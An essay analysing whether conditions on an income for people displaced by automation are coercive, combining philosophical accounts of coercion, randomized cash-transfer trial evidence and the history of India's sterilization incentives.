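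Garnett thinks people use "coercion" for two different things. One is a wrong that can void an agreement, for which he accepts something close to Wertheimer's test. The other is the harm of having to serve somebody else's purposes, which Millum and Garnett call coercion as subjection in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*. It occurs when a person does something because it is their only way to avoid an outcome they find unacceptable, and somebody with aims they do not share has helped to make it the only way.

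Millum and Garnett's main example is a company that offers $100 for joining a drug trial to people who live on less than a dollar a day. The participants' consent is valid because the company has no duty to give them money. They are still subject to the company's will, though the $100 may well outweigh the harm. A local ethics committee wants to cut the payment to make it less coercive. Millum and Garnett say this is a mistake, because the degree of subjection depends on how bad the alternative is, not on how good the offer is. For the same reason, a government could not make a conditional income less coercive by making it less generous.

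### The argument about income after automation

A government that puts a condition on people's main income might seem to be doing what the corrupt pharmacist does. The argument runs:

1. People who can no longer earn a living are entitled to an income.
2. The payer will withhold it from those who do not comply.
3. Those people have no acceptable alternative.
4. So the condition is a threat, and it coerces the people who give in.

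Most of the dispute is about entitlement. If a government creates a new income, nobody had it before, so a condition seems only to set the terms of a gift. An article in Clinical Researcher (2019) applies this reasoning to medical trials, arguing that volunteers are not entitled to an incentive payment, so offering one cannot harm them, however large, whereas threatening to withdraw a payment they are entitled to could.

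The natural reply is that a right can exist before anyone honors it, as the slave's right to freedom did. Millum and Garnett also allow that researchers who work for a government, unlike those who work for a drug company, may have duties toward the people they recruit, and a state's duties to its own citizens are presumably stronger. The statistical baseline also changes once a government has paid an income for several years and people have signed leases and had children relying on it. Adding a condition then resembles the dealer's extra demand, even if the same condition would have been part of an offer at the start.

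These replies are limited because the usual argument for a right to support, that nobody should go hungry or homeless in a country that can prevent it, justifies only an income floor. A condition on the upper part of Musk's universal high income would be a threat only if people also had a right to a share of what the machines produce.

The objection that declining to give is different from taking away fails under Wertheimer's test if people are entitled to the payment, since the corrupt pharmacist also only withholds. A better objection is that people who refuse a condition often don't lose everything. Atkinson and Lee would both have left other welfare in place, so the argument applies to their schemes only if that welfare is too low to live on. Officials may also enforce a condition laxly, as De Wispelaere and Stirton expect with participation income. But Nozick requires only that the threat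 be credible, and a rule that officials enforce in one case in a hundred can still control someone who could not get by without the payment.

Some people will have an acceptable alternative to the payment and others will not. Partway through automation, some will have savings, a working spouse or occasional jobs, though relying on a spouse may only replace the state's conditions with a partner's. In Anthropic's worst scenario, a large share of the workforce would have few other sources of income. But the surgery case shows that a lack of alternatives does not by itself make a conditional payment coercive. People must also be entitled to the payment, so critics of conditions must argue about what people are owed.

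Even if all three premises hold, a supporter of conditions can answer that states routinely threaten people, often rightly, as in Garnett's example of a fair penalty for drunk driving. On Wertheimer's view, such a penalty does not coerce, because nobody has a right to escape it. Others would say it coerces justifiably, as a police officer does when ordering a gunman to drop his weapon. Either way, the supporter has to explain what justifies the condition, and the most serious answer is that it requires a fair return for the payment.

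### Whether a condition is a fair return

Stuart White bases his defense of participation income on the idea of a fair return, which he develops in *The Civic Minimum* (2003). He asks people to make a decent productive contribution in proportion to their abilities, and he counts care as a contribution. On this view the entitlement is itself conditional, and the condition resembles an employer's warning to do the job or lose it. A person who could contribute but will not has no right to the full income, so withholding it leaves them no worse off than they ought to be.

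White argues that the duty applies in full only where the economy is otherwise reasonably just, with decent opportunities to contribute and fair rewards for contributing. A state would not meet this condition if it demanded 35 hours a week of job search from people for whom no jobs existed.

In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher and leading defender of basic income, took up the hardest case, people who choose not to work. John Rawls had suggested that people who surf all day off Malibu should not expect public funds. Van Parijs imagines two people with equal talents and plots of land, one of whom wants to work long hours while the other prefers leisure. If the hard worker wants to use part of the other's plot, he should pay for it. The person who prefers leisure then has an income without working, and has taken nothing that the worker produced without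 the extra land.

On this view, a basic income is rent owed to everyone for things no living person made, such as land, inherited wealth and accumulated technology. Van Parijs adds jobs to the list. He argues that when jobs are scarce, workers earn more than employers would need to pay to fill the posts, and people without jobs have a claim on the surplus. He answers White that reciprocity governs how people divide the gains from cooperating, while a basic income shares out what they had before they began to cooperate.

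Critics reply that someone who does not want a job or a field has no claim to be paid for leaving it to others. This objection has some force while most output depends on other people's effort. As automation makes jobs scarcer, it enlarges the surplus that Van Parijs wants to share. If the jobs then disappear, so does the surplus attached to them, and his case rests on resources and technology, which by then account for nearly all output. The owners could still say that they took risks and built the machines, which would justify some reward but hardly a requirement that everyone else perform services in order to eat.

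White's principle also limits which conditions are legitimate, because it supports only those that require a contribution to the common product, such as care, teaching or useful work. It therefore doesn't justify rules about what recipients smoke, whom they criticize or how many children they have.

### Undue inducement and exploitation

Critics of conditional payments often confuse coercion with undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it undermines a person's judgment or the voluntariness of their choice. The concept of undue inducement comes mainly from medical research. *Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) reports a British survey of 264 people about trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In the survey, 57% agreed that large payments could force people to take part, and 72% agreed that such payments could impair judgment.

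In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that such worries are almost always mistaken. In his view, an inducement is undue only if it leads people to accept clearly excessive risks. An ethics committee should already have rejected any trial with such risks, so he concludes that payment for an approved trial cannot be an undue inducement. He also compares payment with wages, which lead people to do things they would otherwise not do. The Bioethics Today commentary *Unduly Induce Us, Please* observes that, in this account, the unreasonable risk is all that makes an inducement wrong.

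*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence suggesting that large payments do not make people misjudge risks and may make them more cautious. In two experiments reported in *An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2017), incentives biased the information that people sought, though this behavior is also consistent with rational choice. Al and colleagues worry instead that someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to join a trial may find the money impossible to refuse, and so take part against their own will even if the trial is perfectly safe. Until there is better evidence, they suggest limiting incentives to 100 euros on top of any payment for expenses and time.

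The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards argues that a person may dislike one part of a package and still want the whole, a view that Wilkinson (2015) largely endorses in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*. People accept dreary jobs for good pay, and it would be strange if they could consent to a slightly attractive offer but not to a very attractive one. Al and colleagues respond that consent to research must meet a higher standard than consent to work, because researchers intervene on people's bodies. They propose looking for unusually high rates of regret and withdrawal as signs that the choice was not really people's own.

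Neither position fits a living income well. Emanuel's reasoning works because a committee screens out unreasonable demands beforehand, and a legislature setting conditions has no such committee. If "unreasonable" covers only risks to health, his test would also allow paying people to keep quiet about politics. Al and colleagues describe the reluctant recipient well, but their remedy of a small payment would leave people who depend on it poorer. An unconditional income floor would address the same problem by making the conditional payment easier to refuse.

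Exploitation concerns the fairness of the terms. Wilkinson holds that a person is exploited when they get too little or bear too much and their consent is defective. Garnett distinguishes exploitation from coercion with the example of a destitute man who sells a kidney for $1,000. If the buyer paid a million dollars, the man would have just as little choice, but it would be hard to say that the buyer exploited him.

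Suppose a government paid $1,000 a month for assigned work. The rate would be about $23 an hour for 10 hours a week, but about $6.60, below the federal minimum wage, for Atkinson's 35 hours. If people are owed the $1,000 anyway, though, they are working for nothing. If the work is also useless, nobody gains from it, so "exploitation" is probably the wrong word for the government's power over how people spend their time.

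### Whether it matters who caused the lack of options

In Zimmerman's island example, whether the offer to Q is coercive depends on how Q came to be on the island. Zimmerman is likewise inclined to say that a trader who corners the market in penicillin and charges a sick customer an outrageous price coerces, while a trader whose stock happens to be the last in the world merely exploits. He adds that intention sometimes matters. A prosecutor who brings a weak charge to frighten a suspect into a plea bargain coerces, but one who brings a charge he can sustain does not.

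By this standard, a company that automates its factory to save money and is later taxed to fund an income has not coerced anyone, since it did not cut the jobs to make people accept conditions. A government that closed off other ways of living to keep people on the payment, for example by banning small farms or emigration, would be coercing them as the kidnapper does. Ordinary property law is harder to classify because it keeps people without capital away from machines that could support them, but is rarely meant to make them obey.

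Wilkinson thinks that the cause of a person's predicament affects whether their consent is valid, as well as who is to blame. Bad luck alone does not void consent, but other people's wrongdoing can, even when the person receiving the consent is innocent. If a man agrees to donate a kidney because somebody has threatened to kill him, his consent is defective even if the surgeon doesn't know about the threat. Wilkinson suggests that governments that knowingly fail in their duty to relieve poverty may be doing something close to coercion, which would cast doubt on poor women's consent to paid surrogacy.

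He does not conclude that anyone should ban surrogacy. He borrows another argument from Radcliffe Richards, about parents who want to pay a ransom for a kidnapped child. Their consent to the deal is plainly defective, but it would be absurd for the police to stop them for that reason, because they would then have even fewer options. Likewise, abolishing a conditional income because its recipients cannot freely consent would hurt those recipients. Unlike the surrogacy client, however, the government can keep paying and drop the condition.

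### Five conditions on the whole income

Suppose a state pays adults with no other income 1,000 a month and stops the whole payment if they break a condition. Assume that the state owes at least enough to live on to people who cannot earn, and leave open whether it may ask for a contribution in return. The table gives the results for five conditions, and for a version in which 600 is unconditional and covers basic needs, so the state can withdraw only the other 400.

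| Condition | All 1,000 at stake | Only a bonus of 400 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| School attendance | Reasonable demand, excessive penalty | An offer; consent holds |
| Training hours | Depends on what the state may ask in return | An offer, much like a wage |
| Drug test | A threat, with no contribution to justify it | An offer, though an intrusive one |
| Sterilization | A threat; consent fails | No threat, but strong reasons remain to forbid it |
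| Refraining from protest | A threat; consent fails | No threat to the individual, but a harm to others |

**School attendance.** Most countries already require parents to send their children to school, so the condition takes away no right. Most parents also want their children in school, so they share the payer's aim. London, Borasky and Bhan (2012), in *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion*, see cash for school attendance as a case in which money can help people do what they already value. The problem is the penalty, because this rule would leave a destitute parent's child without food, just as a court fine of 1,000 a month for truancy would.

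If Van Parijs is right that the income is a share of common assets, the state may not require hours of training in return for it, and the condition is a threat. If White is right, the state may ask for a contribution, but training only prepares people to contribute. A course that leads to work in a care home fits his principle, while a course for a job that machines now do wastes the trainee's time and gives nothing back to anyone.

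Reciprocity cannot justify a drug test as a condition of income, because a urine sample doesn't show whether a person cares for a neighbor or teaches a class. Some people with addictions want to stop, and London and colleagues argue that payment can strengthen their autonomy by rewarding progress toward a goal they chose. But this argument only supports rewarding people who ask for help. Under a drug test rule, someone who tried to stop and failed would lose the money they need for food and rent, without ever having had a real choice about complying.

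The state has no right to demand sterilization as a condition of income, and refusing would cost people money they need and are owed, so both parts of Wertheimer's test for coercion are met. A full explanation before signing would not make the consent valid, because the defect lies in the proposal. If the state owed nobody an income, however, the proposal would count as an offer under Wertheimer's test and the consent would be valid, a result that few people would accept. Feinberg's account avoids this result by looking at the pressure on the person. Kiener describes another solution, which treats a proposal as illegitimate if it ties a lawful act to a demand that has no proper connection with it, as blackmail does. A payment meant to keep people alive has no proper connection with their fertility.

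Making income conditional on refraining from protest fits Nozick's definition of coercion most closely, since the payer's whole aim is to keep people from doing something. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who takes away his subjects' liberties and then returns them as privileges to those who perform disagreeable tasks. Here the government would instead withhold income unless people gave up a liberty. It would also be the main beneficiary of the condition, so its aims would be directly opposed to the recipients'.

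### The same conditions on a bonus

With 600 a month guaranteed, a person who refuses a condition still has what the state owes them and an acceptable way to live, so the condition meets neither part of Wertheimer's test for coercion. It is also not coercion as subjection, because nobody has to comply to avoid disaster. Millum and Garnett compare this to someone with an adequate salary who gets a better job offer. Declining may be foolish, but nothing forces them to accept.

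School and training conditions then become fairly ordinary offers. A drug test does too, although the state would still have to explain why it wants the information, and people who refuse the test to protect their privacy would give up 400 a month.

Sterilization remains different even though the consent might pass the test. A bonus of 400 a month from age 25 to 65 comes to 192,000, a lot of money to someone living on 600 a month. A trainee who regrets a course can leave it, but sterilization is usually permanent, so the regret that Al and colleagues propose to measure would come too late to be of use. They also object that the burden of large incentives may fall mainly on the poor, which seems very likely here. Radcliffe Richards could reply that a ban deprives poor people of an option they want, but that reply is weak when the payer is the state, which could give them the 400 without the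 operation.

A bonus for staying away from protests would be dangerous even if it didn't coerce anyone. Each recipient could reason that one more demonstrator makes little difference and take the money. If nearly everyone did so, protest would no longer be a check on the government, even for people who had refused the bonus. The recipients' consent cannot make up for that loss, because other people also depend on the protests they agreed to skip.

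The results for the bonus hold only while the floor is enough to live on. If prices rose by 3% a year and the government raised the bonus but not the floor, after ten years the floor of 600 would buy what about 446 buys now. The conditions would be worded the same, but refusing them would be much harder, and people who had agreed not to protest would find it hard to object.

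## Randomized trials of cash with and without conditions

Experiments can measure how much a condition changes what people do, and who loses the payment because of it. The simplest kind offers conditional cash to some randomly chosen villages and nothing to others. If more children then go to school in the villages offered cash, the program worked, but the result does not show whether families responded to the condition or to the extra money.

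Separating the effect of the money from the effect of the condition takes three randomly chosen groups. One gets no payment, one gets cash without conditions, and one gets the same cash with a condition. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the money, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the condition. Researchers have to count everyone who received an offer, including people who broke the rule and lost the money. Dropping them would leave the people who found the condition easy to meet, and the condition would look more successful than it was.

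### Conditional cash against no cash

Mexico's Progresa, the model for most later programs, began in 1997. It paid poor rural families if their children attended school and the family kept up its clinic visits. The average payment was about $43 a month, or 20% of household consumption. The government chose by lottery which villages joined first, so researchers could compare them with villages that joined later. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* (Howard, Balen and Widerquist, 2022) cites Progresa as a well-known trial whose participants did not know they were in one.

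Progresa kept some children in school, but fewer than its reputation suggests. Among 15-year-olds who were enrolled at the start, the program lowered the dropout rate by 6.4 percentage points, to 31.3%, which means it prevented about one dropout in six. Parker and Vogl found in 2018 that children who grew up with the program got 1.3 more years of schooling, and that the women among them, but not the men, earned more. By 2011, similar programs in 18 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean reached about 135 million people.

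Progresa had no unconditional group, so the evidence on its condition is indirect. Some families received the money without the condition because of administrative problems. Alan de Brauw and John Hoddinott compared them with the rest and found that the condition made no difference in primary school but mattered when children moved up to secondary school. These families were not chosen at random, so they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

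From 2007 to 2010, Opportunity NYC's Family Rewards program offered low-income families in New York cash for school attendance and exam results, medical checkups and full-time work. MDRC evaluated it with about 4,800 families, half of them selected by lottery to take part. Participating families received an average of more than $8,700 in rewards over the three years, and poverty fell while the payments lasted. Elementary and middle school pupils did no better at school, but high school students who were already good readers when the program began did. Much of the money must have rewarded things families already did. The trial had no group receiving unconditional cash, so it can't show whether the fall in poverty depended on the conditions.

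### Three trials that separated the condition from the money

Three African trials, which all ran for two years from 2008, came closer to the three-group design.

| | Malawi | Morocco | Burkina Faso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,284 unmarried schoolgirls aged 13 to 22 | Families with children aged 6 to 15 in 318 rural school areas | Poor families with children up to 15 in 75 villages |
| Comparison for conditional cash | Unconditional cash; no cash | Labeled cash; no cash | Unconditional cash; no cash |
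| Condition | 80% school attendance each month | At most four absences a month | 90% attendance each quarter; quarterly clinic visits for children under seven |
| Payment as a share of household spending | About 10% | About 5% | About 7% |

*Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) reports on the Malawi trial, the first to compare conditional and unconditional cash by random assignment. Parents received $4 to $10 a month and the girls $1 to $5. In the conditional group, a girl who attended less than 80% of school days lost the next month's payment, but she stayed in the program and the payments resumed once she attended again. In the unconditional group, families only had to collect the cash.

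When interviewers asked the girls whether they were enrolled, the unconditional group reported higher enrollment than the conditional group, but their teachers reported the opposite. The results differed because some girls overstated their enrollment. Attendance registers showed that 17% of the girls who received no payment and said they were enrolled had not attended a single day that term. The rate was as high in the unconditional group, but only about half as high in the conditional group, whose attendance the program was checking. These girls had no money at stake in their answers, so a program that paid people for care work on their word alone should expect a good deal of exaggeration.

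According to teachers, unconditional cash reduced dropout 43% as much as conditional cash did. Among girls who stayed enrolled, those in the conditional group attended about ten more days a year than girls who received no payments, and scored slightly higher in English.

Unconditional cash, however, did more than conditional cash to reduce marriage and pregnancy. By the end of the trial, 18% of the girls without payments had married. Unconditional cash lowered that figure by 7.9 percentage points, or 44%, while conditional cash barely changed it. About a quarter of the girls without payments had been pregnant. Unconditional cash reduced that share by 27%, and conditional cash again had almost no effect.

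To explain the difference, Baird and colleagues divided the girls by how they would respond to each offer. About 61% would stay in school with unconditional cash, many of them even with no cash. Another 8% would stay only if the money depended on it. The remaining 31% would drop out either way, and would keep receiving money only if it was unconditional. Hardly any girls in school were married. About half of the dropouts were married in both the conditional group and the group without payments, but the rate was about half that among dropouts still receiving unconditional cash. The condition therefore kept 8% of the girls in school while cutting off payments to the 31% who were most likely to marry early.

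If the only aim is schooling, conditional cash was cheaper than unconditional cash. The smallest conditional payment, $5 a month for parent and daughter together, raised enrollment as much as the larger ones did. Unconditional cash matched that effect only when parents received more than $10 a month. The conditional program also made fewer payments, 14.1 per girl out of a possible 20, compared with 17.9 in the unconditional group, because girls who stopped attending lost theirs.

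Baird and colleagues suggest that the condition worked best when families most needed cash, because it raised attendance most in the first school term, when food is scarce. That would fit the argument that conditions have force because people need the money, but the evidence is thin. In 2009, the difference in first-term attendance between the two cash groups could have been due to chance. The difference was clear only in early 2010, after the payments had ended.

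In a companion paper, Baird, de Hoop and Özler (2013) found that the cash improved the girls' mental health unless it went to their parents on condition that the girls attended school. That arrangement may have made the girls feel responsible for money their families relied on.

The gains from unconditional cash did not last after the payments stopped. More than two years later, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019) found in *When the Money Runs Out* that the unconditional group had caught up with the others after a wave of marriages and births. But children born to these girls during the program were taller for their age. Conditional cash had lasting effects on schooling and births only among girls who had already left school when the program began. The program offered all of those girls conditional cash, so the trial does not show whether unconditional cash would have brought them back to school.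 Their extra schooling produced no detectable gain in earnings.

*Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) compared conditional payments with a labeled transfer in Morocco, where the government wanted a cheaper program. Headmasters signed families up at the local school, and flyers presented the money as a way to keep children from dropping out, but families receiving the labeled transfer kept it even if their children stopped attending. After two years, 73.7% of children in areas without payments were attending school. The labeled transfer raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points. Attendance was about 2 points lower with the condition than with the label alone.

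The shortfall was larger among children who had already dropped out. Without payments, 14.7% of them were back in school after two years. The labeled transfer added 12.1 percentage points and the conditional versions between 6 and 8, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Parents may have thought the conditional money was not worth pursuing if they expected their child to miss school often.

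Few families in the Moroccan trial knew about the condition. At the end of the second year, about 15% of parents in the conditional areas thought the payment depended on attendance, compared with about 12% in the labeled areas. Enrolled children rarely missed school, so few families lost money, and payments arrived months late in irregular amounts. The trial is therefore good evidence that labeled payments work, but it does little to show that conditions fail when people understand them.

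Parents in all the payment groups came to think that education paid off more, which Benhassine and colleagues consider a likely reason for the results. A label that works by persuading parents would be much less effective if schooling no longer led to wages. An extra year of schooling cost about $89 in transfers and $10 in administration.

In Burkina Faso, Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga (2013) separated the two kinds of cash more clearly by paying everyone in the market square or at the chief's house, so that nothing connected the unconditional money with schools. *Cash Transfers and Child Schooling* starts from the fact that poor parents there choose which of their children to send to school. Only 24% of households had enrolled all their children, and boys, older children and those who did well on ability tests were more likely to go.

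The condition made almost no difference for children whom parents already preferred to send to school, but it mattered much more for other children. Conditional cash raised boys' enrollment by 21.8% and unconditional cash by 22.2%. Conditional cash also raised enrollment by 20.3% among girls, 37.3% among younger children and 36.2% among children with low test scores, while unconditional cash had either no clear effect or a significantly smaller one in these groups. Extra money alone led parents to enroll more of the children they already preferred to send. The condition led them to enroll the others too, because each child had a separate payment.

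A second paper, *Evidence from a Randomized Evaluation of the Household Welfare Impacts* (Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga, 2016), found the same pattern in health. Conditional cash increased preventive clinic visits for young children and unconditional cash did not. Neither kind improved scores in math or French, so the condition brought more children to school without measurable gains in learning. Some families in the conditional villages also missed out on the money. By the end of the first school year, 85.3% of families there were receiving money for at least one child, compared with 94.5% in the unconditional villages.

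The Burkina Faso results are the best evidence that conditions can protect children whose parents would choose differently. They also help explain the results in Morocco, where over 90% of rural children already started primary school, so an attendance rule had less to change.

### Reviews of many programs

These three trials differ in how strictly each program enforced its rule, and a wider review found that enforcement matters more than whether a program is officially called conditional. *Conditional, Unconditional and Everything in Between* (Baird, Ferreira, Özler and Woolcock, 2014) pooled 35 studies. Conditional programs had larger effects on enrollment than unconditional ones, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers then grouped the programs by enforcement. Programs with no schooling condition, or one that officials barely checked, raised the odds of enrollment by 18%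 to 25%. Programs that monitored attendance and penalized absence raised the odds by 60%.

Odds are the number of enrolled children for each child who is not enrolled. If half of all children are in school, raising the odds by 18% brings enrollment to about 54%, and raising them by 60% brings it to about 62%. The studies cover different programs in different countries, so some of the difference may come from larger payments or better schools in places where governments can enforce rules. Effects on test scores were small at best in every group.

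Similar evidence comes from Brazil. Benhassine and colleagues describe research by Kaufmann, La Ferrara and Brollo, who found that attendance rose when families received a formal warning about absences, and again when they began to lose money. The school conditions therefore worked best when families had reason to fear them, which Nozick's definition of coercion also requires.

Results from the newest review favor conditions for young children. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* (Fernald, Tsai and Gertler, 2026) combined 16 randomized trials with 29,887 children under eight in low- and middle-income countries. On average, cash improved thinking skills by 0.08 standard deviations and language by 0.09, enough to move a typical child from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Conditional cash alone improved language by 0.18. Conditional programs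 improved social and emotional skills by 0.17 without extra services and 0.13 with them, while almost none of the unconditional programs had an effect on these skills.

Those averages support conditions less strongly than they appear to. None of the 16 trials compared conditional with unconditional cash in the same place. The figures for conditional cash without extra services come from two or three estimates in Mexico and Honduras, and the effect on thinking skills was 0.10 in one and 0.52 in the other. Most of the unconditional programs were in Africa and Asia, where cash of any kind had effects close to zero. Mexico's payments came to about a quarter of household income, far more than in most other programs. Conditions therefore varied along with region and payment size, and Fernald and colleagues call their findings exploratory for reasons like these.

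Some conditions also brought children into contact with services that could have helped on their own. Families in Honduras and Nicaragua had to take young children to health checkups. An unconditional program in Bangladesh paid only about 5% of monthly income, but health workers visited to show mothers how to play with their babies. It improved children's thinking skills by 0.32 standard deviations, more than any other program except the one in Honduras. Extra services added more to unconditional than to conditional programs, which suggests that a government could get some of the benefit of a condition by offering the service and letting parents choose it. Fernald and colleagues recommend testing this with trials that vary the cash and the services separately.

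A meta-analysis covered 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programs in poorer countries. Its abstract, which appears in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reports gains in ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, food security, school enrollment and psychological well-being. Recipients also worked more on average, plausibly because many are self-employed farmers or traders who had lacked the money for animals, seed or stock.

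### Whether unconditional cash makes people stop working

In the United States, the main objection to unconditional income is that recipients will stop working. The American Enterprise Institute still argued in November 2026, in *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity*, that basic income makes people dependent. Its own review of the evidence, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, gives a more complicated picture. Between 2017 and 2025, at least 122 American pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, and The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* puts the average payment at $616 a month for about a year and a half.

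Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the review's 30 randomized trials, but it fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest, which had 55% of all recipients.

If both figures are simple averages, the other 26 trials must have averaged a gain of about 1.4 points. Weighting the two groups of trials by number of recipients turns the overall gain of 0.8 points into a loss of roughly 1 point. This rough calculation shows how the 30 trials can average a gain even though most recipients were in trials that showed a loss.

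Small trials are very imprecise. If half of the people in a trial would have a job without the payments, chance alone could easily make the employment rates of two groups of 100 differ by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 people in the comparison group, the margin falls to about 4 points. A gain of 1.4 points in small trials is therefore weak evidence of an effect, although averaging over 26 of them helps.

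Chance is probably not the whole explanation. Many of the pilots lost track of a large share of their participants. If people without payments stop answering surveys when they find work, the comparison group looks worse than it is and the payments look more effective than they are. Selective publication could also matter. According to The Daily Economy, only 52 of the 122 pilots have published any outcomes, and a city that had promoted its pilot might be slower to publish a disappointing result. The payments may also differ in size and duration. Few people will leave a job for a few hundred dollars a month that stops after a year, but a larger, longer payment gives them more freedom to do so.

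*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a large and unusually generous trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. According to Pathways to Work, a federal register of employment research that gives the trial's design its top rating, 42% of the sample were unemployed and 32% had a disability.

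Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment reduced recipients' other income by about $2,000 a year. Because the two groups' payments differed by $11,400 a year, each extra dollar lowered other income by about 18 cents, leaving recipients much better off overall. The larger payment had no significant effect on degree completion, though younger recipients may have studied more, and Vivalt and colleagues concluded that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work. Lee and Susskind might have hoped that people would spend the freed time on study or service. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but it then returned to the comparison group's level.

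Supporters of guaranteed income interpret the pilots differently. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, examines more than 40 American programs and concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programs it assessed on that point. This count gives a pilot with 100 people as much weight as one with 1,000. The evidence also includes programs that did not assign cash by lottery and accounts from participants. Many pilots began during the pandemic, when many people were out of work, and some participants would have found full-time jobs anyway as the economy recovered.

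The four large trials deserve the most weight. Unconditional cash lowered employment by 3.2 percentage points, or about 3 more people out of work in every 100, so it reduces employment somewhat but does not make recipients in general stop working. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* expresses the effect as an income elasticity of −0.18, meaning that a 10% rise in income lowers employment by about 1.8%. This is close to earlier estimates from other kinds of research.

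None of this shows that a work condition would do better. The American pilots compared cash with little or no cash, so they didn't measure how many people would have worked, or lost the money, under a rule like the 10 weekly hours in RISE. The employment result also matters less as automation advances, because when employers have few jobs to fill, a person who leaves one may make room for somebody who wants it.

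### What the trials cannot show

The conditions in these experiments were mild, and most required parents to do something for their own children. School attendance and clinic visits take time, but many families already wanted them. Only the New York program paid adults for work, and none of these trials required volunteering or care for a neighbor. They provide little evidence about adults without children who must do 35 hours of approved activity a week.

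The trial that came closest to testing a rule about family life was in Bangladesh, where girls aged 15 to 17 could get cooking oil if they stayed unmarried. The designers made the oil worth more than the extra dowry that parents pay when a daughter marries later. In *A Signal to End Child Marriage* (2023), Buchmann and colleagues found that girls who were eligible for two years were 19% less likely to marry underage. So a modest incentive can change a decision as personal as marriage. But these girls only had to wait a few years, which the law and most of their own interests already favored. The trial is poor evidence of how people would respond to a limit on births, which would require a permanent sacrifice that many do not want to make.

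The payments were also small compared with a living income. The three African programs paid 5% to 10% of household spending, and Progresa paid about 20%. The American trial paid $1,000 a month, but recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs and skills. Landry (2024), writing from an institute that favors guaranteed income, warns against treating pilots like drug trials, in which a good result for a small group justifies giving the treatment to everyone. A permanent universal payment could change wages, prices, taxes and attitudes to work, and a pilot in one town cannot change any of these much.

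Most importantly, people could refuse the condition and live as they had before. A Malawian girl who left school lost about $10 a month, and her family still had its farm or wages. The payment was much like a bonus on top of an income floor, except that the floor was often extreme poverty. If wages disappeared and the conditional payment became a family's main income, refusing would cost the family nearly everything it lives on. Far more people would probably comply than the 69% who stayed in school in Malawi, simply because they would need the money.

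Researchers are unlikely to run the experiment that would settle the matter. For many years, it would have to provide all the income of people who had no other way to earn a living, and then take that income away from those who disobeyed a rule. No ethics committee should approve that. The closest substitutes are cases in which governments have imposed such rules on people who depended on government support, without random assignment and often without consent.

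## The record of payments and penalties for having fewer children

Governments began paying people to have fewer children in the 1950s, and several later withheld jobs, housing or food from people who had too many. Their record is the closest thing to a test of Miessler's prediction that an income for people without work will bring limits on births. None of these governments paid a basic income, and most of the people involved had some kind of work. But many relied on the state for food rations, medical care or housing, and officials could require sterilization in return.

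### India before the Emergency

India made family planning national policy in 1952. For the next decade the program consisted mostly of clinics and middle-class volunteers who visited poorer women to talk about contraception. In the late 1950s the southern state of Madras, now Tamil Nadu, began to pay for sterilization. A man or woman who had the operation received 30 rupees, and the "motivator" who brought them in received 10. R. A. Gopalaswami, the official who promoted the scheme, intended it for the poor from the beginning. Sreenivas (2021), in *Regulating Reproduction in the Era of the Planetary "Population Bomb"*, quotes his reasoning. He thought ordinary contraceptives were enough for people who could be "largely left to themselves", but that the mass of the people would not limit births without government action and needed surgery.

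India's central government adopted payments in 1966. It gave states 11 rupees for every IUD (a contraceptive device placed in the womb), 30 for every vasectomy and 40 for every tubectomy (sterilization for women), according to Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*. States could divide the money among patients, staff and recruiters as they liked. Officially, the patient's share made up for lost wages and other costs. Gulhati's *India's Population Policy* (1977), a World Bank staff paper, puts that share at 10 to 30 rupees for a vasectomy in 1968.

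The payments had the most effect where people were hungry. Bihar, which had met only 12% of its IUD target, had a famine in 1966–67. About 100,000 people there took part in the program that year and 200,000 the next, most of them for sterilization, which paid more. In Madhya Pradesh, sterilizations rose from 130,000 to 230,000 in the third year of a drought. The program was growing all over India, so hunger cannot explain the whole increase. But when the central government cut the payments between 1973 and 1975 because it was short of money, sterilizations fell sharply. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, add that educated and wealthy people are usually the first to take up a new service they want, whereas most of the men who had vasectomies were poor and illiterate.

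The government also introduced annual targets in 1966. Officials in Delhi calculated how many sterilizations and IUDs each state should deliver to reach a birth rate of 25 per 1,000 people. States divided their targets among districts, districts among health centers, and health centers among workers. Gulhati reports that workers who missed their quotas could go without salary or lose their jobs.

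Many workers responded by signing up whoever was easiest to persuade. In seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62% of the men who had vasectomies had a wife aged 38 or over, five or more children, or both. Many of these operations could therefore have prevented only a few births. In one district, official records listed 14% of the men as over 50, but researchers who checked in person found that 49% were.

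From 1970, officials organized mass vasectomy camps. The first, in the Ernakulam district of Kerala, paid each man 86 rupees and performed more than 15,000 operations in a month. A second, in July 1971, performed more than 63,000 and paid 114 rupees, which was more than most men at such camps earned in a month.

A few states had meanwhile begun to penalize larger families. Kerala and Mysore stopped giving maternity leave to government employees with three or more children, and Maharashtra proposed denying such families medical treatment. In this period the penalties applied mostly to public employees, while the poor received payments.

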